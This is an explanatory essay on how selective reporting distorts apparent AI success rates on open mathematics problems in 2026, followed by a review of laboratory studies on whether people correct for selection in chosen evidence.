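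In May a separate DeepMind team reported that its best agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or 2.5 percent, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. But the 353 were statements in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, and one problem can give rise to several statements. Adamczewski and Bloom explain that the nine statements came from seven problems and unambiguously resolved only four of them. If the team spent $300 on each statement it tried, the total was about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 for each one it resolved.

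Success rates were much higher in First Proof, a project in which mathematicians gave AI systems ten lemmas from their own unpublished research. In February, OpenAI's internal model solved about five and a DeepMind system solved six. In a second round, with ten new problems, seven received a passing solution from at least one of four systems, so each system may have solved fewer than seven. These problems were new to the models, but the mathematicians had already solved them and knew that they had short proofs.

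### Ten solutions from an unknown number of problems

On 1 August OpenAI published what it called "a selection of ten results" in a post quoted by Human Progress. An unreleased version of its Astra model had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems, and OpenAI put the cost at under $2,000 each. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, pointed out that there was no news on how many other problems had cost $2,000 without being solved.

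A month later a Mastodon user, theHigherGeometer (2026), passed on a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems, which would make the success rate about 2 percent. If that was right, and the failures also cost $2,000 each, the ten solutions cost $1 million in total, or $100,000 each. Even if the rumour is wrong, the advertised price leaves out the cost of any failed attempts. The $2,000 also assumed the prices of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra later cost about twice as much to use.

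The research literature also omits failures. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) examined 32,944 mathematics papers posted between March and August 2026 and identified those that disclosed that AI had contributed to the mathematics. These papers discussed 717 named open problems and described 510 of them (71 percent) as fully resolved.

By the odds formula used above for drug trials, if 3 percent of the attempts behind such papers had succeeded, a resolved problem would have to have been about 80 times as likely to appear as an unresolved one. A filter that strong is plausible, since a failed attempt may consist of one evening with a chatbot.

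### Sixty-eight problems chosen in advance

Adamczewski, of the research institute Epoch AI, and Bloom avoided unreported failures by fixing the list of problems in advance. For their September 2026 benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 open problems on his site. He wanted the most interesting and apparently difficult ones, and each had to be one whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The choice reflects his taste, as he says, and seven of the problems concern a single topic, Sidon sets.

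Five AI models each had one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, without human help or internet access. Each attempt was limited to $300 and 72 hours. To succeed, the model had to prove the conjecture or its negation in Lean. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3 percent. It disproved a conjecture about infinite graphs (problem 74) for $218 and proved one about the prime factors of sums (problem 126) for $247. The other four models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 and OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, solved none.

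A score of two against zero could be luck on its own. A model with a 3 percent chance of solving each conjecture would score zero about 13 percent of the time. But Astra later solved problems 74 and 126 on every attempt, ten in total, each for less than $300, while the other four models had failed at both.

The 3 percent may understate what Astra can do in mathematics, because a model can find a proof and then run out of money translating it into Lean. The proof of the unit distance result, for example, took 18 pages in ordinary prose but 1.2 million lines in Lean, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, mainly because it relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet formalized.

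### Rates per problem, per attempt and per dollar

Adamczewski and Bloom reran Astra on the same conjectures, sometimes with a larger budget or a different setup. Across all runs, it solved five of the 68 at least once.

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| Problem 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| Problem 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
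| Problem 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| Problem 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| The other 63 | None of about 180 | |

The rate per problem is 5 out of 68, or 7.4 percent. More attempts at the same problems can only raise this rate, so it means little without the number of attempts.

The success rate per attempt is 14 out of roughly 200, or 7 percent. It is close to the rate per problem only by coincidence, because Epoch AI ran problems 74 and 126 more often than most. Averaging the success rates of the 68 conjectures, so that each counts equally, gives 4.7 percent, a better estimate of the chance that one attempt at a randomly chosen conjecture from the list will succeed.

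That 4.7 percent is a poor basis for predicting the effect of further attempts, because Astra repeatedly solved the same few problems. If every conjecture had the same chance of being solved on every attempt, three attempts at each would be expected to solve about nine. Astra made about three attempts at each and solved five. It may still solve a conjecture after three failures. If its chance on each attempt is one in three, it will fail all three 30 percent of the time.

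The cost figures differ far more. The 14 successful attempts cost $326 on average. A company that had done this work could truthfully announce that it had solved five important open problems for about $320 each, by quoting the cheapest success on each problem. But all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or more than $44,000 per problem solved, which is about 140 times the announced figure. Most of the money was spent on conjectures that Astra never solved.

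For the benchmark run alone, Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000, which is $300 divided by 3 percent. Astra's prices weren't yet public during the run, so the software calculated the cost of each attempt at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, and the attempts that hit the $300 limit had really cost $545 to $572. To correct for this, Adamczewski and Bloom counted only solutions that cost at most $300 at Astra's real prices, which excluded a third solution, to problem 1, that cost $405. At Astra's real prices, the whole run cost about $37,000, or a little over $12,000 for each of the three solutions.

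### Four thousand problems

OpenAI already had a stronger model by then. On 8 September it announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account. The company had heard rumours that two of the Millennium Prize problems had been solved, so it ran its internal model on all the Millennium Prize problems that were still open and a few other important problems. The agents had the Navier–Stokes proof after about 88 hours.

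Six of the seven Millennium problems were open at the start of the year, which gives a rough denominator for this announcement, but the numerator is disputed. Liu objects that the proof covers fluids under an external force, which experts expected to be a much easier case, and that a proof without the force came only in November, from Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster. The timing also wasn't random. A team that starts work after hearing that someone else has succeeded is more likely to succeed than one that picks a famous problem from a list.

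Yicai's *OpenAI内部模型88小时暴力攻克千禧年数学难题* (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the internal model solved up to 48 percent of a selected set of open problems, nearly three times Astra's best result. Astra's best result must therefore have been about 16 percent, compared with 3 percent on Bloom's set. The same model can look five times as good on one list as on another, although the two tests also differed in budget and in how they checked the answers.

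On 21 September OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reported that the new model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, again without giving the number attempted. Two weeks later, with *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company released 722 papers and, for transparency, statistics on the problems it had tried. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups.

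*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) treats the 372 groups as 372 problems and sorts them by what OpenAI claimed for each. The success rate depends on which problems count.

| What counts as a success | Number | Share of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any result in the release | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution | About 234 | 5.9% |
| A result with a complete Lean proof at release | About 156 | 3.9% |

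Another 27 percent of the 372 were solutions of special cases, which may not be what the person who posed the problem wanted. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs, but this lowers the top figure only to 9.2 percent. Dividing the 722 papers by 4,000 would overstate the rate, at 18 percent, because many problems have more than one paper.

The successes included significant problems. Leech and colleagues found that the release covers 90 of the top 500 problems in mathematics on an AI-ranked list, or 18 percent. OpenAI may not have tried all 500.

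*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. If OpenAI treated the unsolved problems the same way, the success rates per problem and per attempt are nearly equal. The exceptions include one of the most important results, a proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in part of the region where they might have been. OpenAI says this proof didn't come from its standard procedure.

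The average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. This estimate covers only the successes. If the average failure used as much computing, the cost was about 11 times higher per result, or $1,100 to $11,000, and about 17 times higher per full solution. Failures could well have cost more, since an agent that finds a proof can stop early and one that doesn't may run to its limit, as happened in the Epoch AI test.

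### Why the rates don't form a trend

Put in order of date, the figures seem to rise from about 1 percent to 9 percent over the year.

| Date in 2026 | System | Problems attempted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the year | Various, in a public database | Erdős problems | 1–2% |
| January | DeepMind's Gemini | 691 open Erdős problems | 0.6% |
| May | DeepMind's agent | 353 Lean statements | 2.5% |
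| August | OpenAI's Astra | About 500 (rumour) | 2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 68 hard Erdős conjectures | 3% |
| September | OpenAI's internal model | A selected set | Up to 48% |
| October | OpenAI's internal model | About 4,000 | 9.3%, or 5.9% for full solutions |

The rows have different pools, budgets and standards of success, so the table can't show how fast AI improved. Even repeated tests on problems from Bloom's website would be hard to compare, because solved problems leave the pool and the easier ones tend to leave first. Bloom has written that many of the Erdős problems AI solved were obscure, and that their solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. A model of the same ability would have scored worse on the remaining problems.

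The Epoch AI data show how large this effect can be. Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures. If Bloom dropped those five and ran the same model again, its success rate would probably fall from 7 percent to nearly zero, since it has already failed at the other 63 about 180 times. For the same reason, the rise from 1 or 2 percent early in the year to 3 percent in September understates the progress in between. The early attempts could draw on every open problem on the site, including easy ones, while Astra was given a hard selection of the problems other models had failed to solve.

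However, better models are quickly raising the rate. OpenAI began training its internal model on 28 August, while Astra was still its strongest announced model. By 8 September it had published the chart in which the new model solved nearly three times as many problems as Astra. The 3 percent from FrontierMath Erdős therefore described the best available system for a few weeks at most, and the 1 to 2 percent from the start of the year is out of date.

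Epoch AI's benchmark and OpenAI's chart both separate the two effects by giving several models the same fixed list of problems. This makes it possible to compare models, but it doesn't produce one success rate for all of mathematics. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Tao co-wrote, says that its own collection of cases doesn't provide a field-wide estimate either.

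The best-known results since October have been individual successes, such as the Riemann hypothesis and the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves whose solution OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The October release is therefore still the most recent large count of attempts. A mathematician with an open problem in December 2026 could start from its 6 percent rate of full solutions, but would then need to adjust for how the problem compares with OpenAI's 4,000, how much computing power is available, and how much weaker or stronger their model is than the one OpenAI used.

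## Do people allow for selection when they read chosen evidence?

When OpenAI announced ten solved problems in August 2026, readers had to decide how much to allow for the problems it hadn't mentioned. Economists and psychologists have tested how well people do this, and found that on average people allow for selection, but not enough. Most of the tests were in laboratories, where the experimenter can calculate the right answer.

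### One ball out of fifty

Farina and colleagues ran their urn game with 414 students at Columbia University and New York University in 2023. A sender who knows the urn's colour shows a receiver up to K of N balls, and the receiver guesses how likely the urn is to be red. As make up 45 percent of the balls in a red urn and 10 percent in a yellow one.

Each student played one of six versions. In three of them the sender could show one ball from a pool of 1, 10 or 50, and in the others three balls from a pool of 3, 10 or 50. Students stayed in the same role for 30 rounds and changed partners every round. Senders were paid for high guesses and receivers for accurate ones. After each round both players saw the urn's colour and every ball the sender could have shown. The results come from the last 15 rounds, after the players had had time to learn.

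Suppose a receiver sees a single A from a sender who always shows the best ball. A red urn gives at least one A in N draws with probability 1 − 0.55^N, and a yellow urn with probability 1 − 0.9^N. Since the colours are equally likely at the outset,

P(red | A) = (1 − 0.55^N) / [(1 − 0.55^N) + (1 − 0.9^N)]

This is 0.82 for a pool of one, 0.60 for ten and 0.50 for 50. In 50 draws, even a yellow urn gives an A more than 99 percent of the time, so the A provides almost no evidence.

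With a pool of one ball, the average guess after an A was 0.82, which matches the formula. With a pool of 50, it was 0.64. The receivers understood that an A meant less when the sender had 50 balls to choose from, but they lowered their guesses by only a little over half as much as the formula requires.

### How much of the gap was a mistake

Part of the difference between 0.64 and 0.50 was justified, because some senders declined to mislead. In the version with three balls from a pool of 50, 71 percent of senders nearly always showed their best balls. Another 17 percent did so when the urn was red, but often showed poor balls when it was yellow. Farina and colleagues call these senders "deception averse". They earned less as a result, averaging 51 points a round compared with 65 for the first group. Senders like them appeared in all six versions. An A from a sender chosen at random is therefore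 better evidence of a red urn than the formula implies.

To isolate the receivers' mistakes, Farina and colleagues used the senders' actual behaviour as the benchmark instead of the theory's predictions. For each message in each version, they calculated how often it had come from a red urn, which is what a receiver who had learned the senders' habits would have guessed. They subtracted that share from the actual guesses and averaged the differences over all the messages. The table gives the results in percentage points.

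| Balls shown | No more drawn than shown | 10 drawn | 50 drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 | 11.7 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 12.1 |

Receivers guessed too high in every version, though the 5.3 could plausibly be due to chance. The 10.0 covers all messages in its version, not just the A's. Farina and colleagues fitted a straight line to the data, which gives roughly 0.55 as the right response to an A from a pool of 50. By that estimate, about a third of the gap between 0.64 and 0.50 was justified and the rest was a mistake. This split is very approximate, because a straight line is a crude guide to any single message.

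In the same analysis, receivers lowered their guesses by about two-thirds as much as they should have. For one ball of a given quality, guesses were 17 points lower with a pool of 50 than with a pool of one, when they should have been 26 points lower. For three balls, they were 28 points lower, when they should have been 43.

Receivers were worse at adjusting for the difference between a large pool and a very large one. When senders showed three balls, receivers should have been about 12 points more sceptical with a pool of 50 than with a pool of ten, but the difference was only about 3 points. They seem to have reacted mainly to the sender having a choice, and much less to how wide the choice was. If readers of advertisements and news stories do the same, they will make their worst mistakes with examples chosen from very large pools, such as the customers of a big company.

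Farina and colleagues told the players N and K so that a wrong idea of the pool size couldn't explain their mistakes. Most real audiences have to work out the pool size themselves. A reader of customer testimonials has to think of asking how many customers there were, and then guess the number. Someone who never asks would probably be even more credulous than the players, while someone who imagines an enormous pool might be too sceptical. The game also used coloured urns and lettered balls, so nobody had a prior opinion to defend.

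### Evidence that doesn't come to mind

An average adjustment of two-thirds could mean that everybody adjusts by two-thirds, or that some people adjust fully and others not at all. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) found mostly the second pattern in a different task. A computer drew six numbers from the set 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants had to estimate their average. They saw one of the numbers and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed all the remaining numbers on the side they had picked, adding some from the other side if there were fewer than three.

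Suppose a participant sees 130 and says "above". The other five numbers are 110, 130, 150, 50 and 70, so the computer shows the first three. The four visible numbers average 130. Both missing numbers must be below 100, so the best guess for each is 70 and the best estimate of the overall average is 110. A participant who forgets the missing numbers will answer 130.

Participants had to answer questions about the procedure correctly before they could start, including which numbers the computer would show. Even so, their estimates leaned more towards their first guess than those of a control group who saw a 70 or a 130 on the screen in place of each missing number. For 60 percent of participants, their most typical answer was either exactly right or exactly the average of the visible numbers. Farina and colleagues show that a similar mixture of receivers, some who fully understand selection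 and some who take everything at face value, would also explain the pattern of mistakes in their game.

Enke then asked whether people find it hard to correct for missing numbers or don't think of them. In one variant, the computer hid four of eight numbers at random, so there was no selection to correct for, and many participants still averaged what they could see. In two other variants, any number missing after a first guess of "above" had to be a 70, but the visible numbers were round in one variant and awkward in the other. Participants neglected the missing 70s more often when the visible numbers were awkward, even though they spent longer on the problem. The correction was equally easy in both variants, so the harder arithmetic probably kept participants from thinking about the missing numbers.

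*Beware of samples! A cognitive-ecological sampling approach to judgment biases* argues that people cannot understand and control for how a sample came about. This claim is hard to reconcile with the fact that participants passed a test on the selection rule, and with the large effect of small reminders.

Legal disputes raise this problem because a client usually hears one side's case first. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, gave 137 students summaries of six lawsuits. In one, a drugstore had a union representative arrested for talking to employees on the shop floor, and he sued the store. Some students read both sides' arguments, some read only one side's, and some read only the background. All of them estimated how many of 20 jurors who had read both sides would favour the plaintiff.

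Brenner and colleagues made it easy for students to allow for the arguments they hadn't read. They repeatedly told students that the jurors had seen more than the students had. The background material contained all the facts, so neither side's arguments could add new ones. Students who read only the plaintiff's arguments still predicted 12.3 votes for the plaintiff on average, compared with 9.5 among those who read only the defendant's and 11.3 among those who read both.

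The one-sided readers were also more confident. When asked for a range that they were 90 percent sure contained the true number of votes, they gave ranges averaging 10.4 votes wide, compared with 11.1 for those who read both sides. They were no more accurate, and those who had read only the plaintiff's arguments were less accurate. People seem to feel surer when a story is consistent, and an advocate can make a story very consistent by removing all the counterexamples.

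When Brenner and colleagues replaced the written arguments with filmed speeches of nearly four minutes each, the difference between people who saw only one side's case and people who saw only the other's grew from about 3 votes to about 5. In the first experiment, the bias was greatest when both sides had strong and equally persuasive arguments, which is also when a neutral reader most needs to hear both.

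Professional training doesn't reliably lead people to allow for selection. Koehler and Mercer (2009), in *Selection Neglect in Mutual Fund Advertisements*, found that investment companies mostly advertise their better funds, whose median performance rank was between the 79th and 100th percentiles. Such ranks could reflect luck rather than skill, since the best of four funds with average prospects would rank at about the 80th percentile by chance. In an experiment, both novice investors and financial professionals treated the advertised results as typical unless the advertisement made the selection obvious.

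People may ignore even an explicit warning that an example is unusual. Changing Minds' *Biased sampling* describes a 1980 study in which Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett gave people a hardship story about a woman on welfare. They told some readers that she was typical of welfare recipients, told others that she was atypical, and said nothing to the rest. Brenner and colleagues list the study among those showing that people are insensitive to bias in a sample. It is harder to argue here that people merely forget about selection, because the warning came with the story.

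### Silence

The unravelling argument depends on audiences treating silence as bad news. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a simple game between a sender with private information and a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest, and many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what was missing. On average, senders correctly predicted this, so withholding unfavourable information was a sensible strategy.

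*Hiding a Flaw?* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) built on that game and measured how sceptical receivers were. A sender sees a secret number from 1 to 5 and either shows it or says nothing. The sender wants a high guess and the receiver wants an accurate one. In theory, every sender with a number above 1 should reveal it, but senders revealed only 16.5 percent of the 1s and 2s, and 57.2 percent of all numbers. Nearly four in five silent senders were therefore hiding a 1 or a 2, so a guess of about 2 would have been right. Receivers guessed close to 3, the average of all five numbers, as if a sender's silence were unrelated to the number.

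In the urn game, Farina and colleagues could compare receivers' errors when the sender showed no balls with their errors when the sender chose which balls to show. Receivers who saw no balls guessed 10 points too high in the one-ball version, which had no selection, and 15 points too high in the three-ball version. These errors were about as large as the errors after selected balls. But senders with 10 or 50 balls to choose from practically never stayed silent, because they nearly always had something good to show. Selection caused more error overall because it affected almost every message in those versions.

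### Remedies

The simplest remedies have worked best. Enke reduced neglect of the missing numbers by about half with an on-screen note reminding participants of what they couldn't see. Brenner and colleagues did slightly better with a single question. In their experiment, 149 students each read one side's arguments and predicted the votes, but half were first asked to rate how strong the other side's arguments were likely to be. The predictions of students who had read opposite sides differed by 7.1 votes without the question and by 2.7 with it.

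The ratings show that students, on average, expected the arguments they hadn't seen to be almost as strong as the ones they had. So they didn't think poorly of the other side, but they left it out of their predictions until somebody asked about it.

Koehler and Mercer used a simple cue about the set of funds from which the advertised ones were chosen to correct readers' neglect of selection in an advertisement for a large, well-known company, though the result also depended on how well a reader reasoned about statistics. An advocate has little reason to supply such a cue. In all three studies, the experimenter prompted people just before they made a judgment, but a reader at home would have to remember to allow for selection without a prompt.

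Feedback corrects this mistake in some experiments but not in others. According to Farina and Leccese, receivers in the game designed by Jin and colleagues became properly sceptical of silence when they learned the result after each round. But the students in the urn game also saw everything after each round and were still too optimistic in the second half of the session. This may be because mistakes are easier to recognise in the first game. A receiver who guesses 3 and then sees a 1 has plainly been fooled, whereas one who guesses 0.64 after an A and then learns that the urn was yellow may put it down to bad luck. People get even less feedback outside the laboratory, where they seldom find out what an advocate left out.

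Farina and colleagues expect little from forced disclosure. They used the behaviour they had observed to simulate its effect in the version with one ball drawn and one shown, but did not test it on participants. In the simulation, the correlation between the urn's colour and the receiver's guess was 0.32 with voluntary disclosure. Forcing senders to show the ball left it at 0.32 if receivers kept guessing as before, and raised it to 0.34 if the rule led them to interpret each ball correctly on average.

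The gain from a disclosure rule is small, partly because the rule would remove some useful information. When the urn was yellow, deception-averse senders sometimes withheld a good ball, and a receiver could learn something from that. The rule would make them show it. It would also change little when senders had 10 or 50 balls to choose from, because they already filled at least 95 percent of their places without it.

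Letting senders show three balls instead of one helped receivers a great deal when ten balls were drawn, but not when 50 were. With ten drawn, the correlation between colour and guess rose from 0.26 to 0.62. With 50, it fell from 0.23 to 0.15, a drop that could be chance. The result with 50 balls doesn't support Farina and colleagues' claim that showing more evidence always benefits the receiver, though their theory does imply it.

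Farina and Leccese tried making omissions more conspicuous by giving the sender two secret numbers, so that a receiver would often see one number next to a blank. Senders revealed 33.4 percent of their 1s and 2s, about twice as many as before, because they expected receivers to become more suspicious. Receivers didn't, and still guessed about 3 for a hidden number.

### Dismissing everything

Since most people are too trusting, they might do better to ignore interested parties altogether, and the urn game can test this. A guess's score is its squared distance from the truth, counting red as 1 and yellow as 0, so a lower score is better. Someone who ignores the balls and always guesses 0.5 scores 0.25. The table compares this score with those from taking the balls at face value and from allowing correctly for selection, when the sender always shows the best balls.

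| Balls shown | Ignore them | Take them at face value | Allow for selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 1 of 50 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 3 of 10 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| 3 of 50 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.24 |

In all four cases the cynic, who ignores the chosen evidence, does better than the believer, who takes it at face value. After seeing three As, the believer thinks a red urn is 99 percent likely, but a sender with 50 balls to choose from can nearly always find three As in a yellow urn. When the sender chooses the three balls from only ten, however, the cynic ignores excellent evidence. Allowing for selection would have cut the cynic's error by almost three-quarters.

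The senders in the experiment were more honest than the table assumes, so receivers lose more by being cynical. A receiver who knew how these senders behaved could have scored about 0.21 in both versions with a pool of 50. Degan, Li and Xie (2023), in *An experimental investigation of persuasion through selective disclosure of evidence*, similarly found that decision-makers didn't allow enough for a persuader's manipulation of the evidence, but could still benefit from it.

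Participants in these experiments showed little sign of being too cynical. The closest case was a group of receivers in the urn game who saw all three balls drawn and guessed about 3 points too low, which could easily be chance. However, the players had no grudge against each other and knew that the balls were genuine. People may be much more inclined to dismiss a political opponent's list of examples, and an urn game can't test that.

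In *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, Fang, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) modelled how listeners might respond to a speaker without simply believing or dismissing what they hear. In their example, an investigator funded by a drug company truthfully reports that some patients improved, but doesn't mention that most did not. A credulous listener assumes that the speaker is trying to be informative. A vigilant listener considers that the speaker may be trying to persuade, and compares the statement with others the speaker could have made. If most patients had improved, the investigator would probably have said "most".

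The credulous listener learned quickly from cooperative speakers but was easy to mislead. The vigilant listener got closer to the truth, even when the speaker cared only about persuasion, but needed more statements to do so. Vigilance therefore slows learning from an honest speaker, because the listener is guarding against a bias that isn't there.
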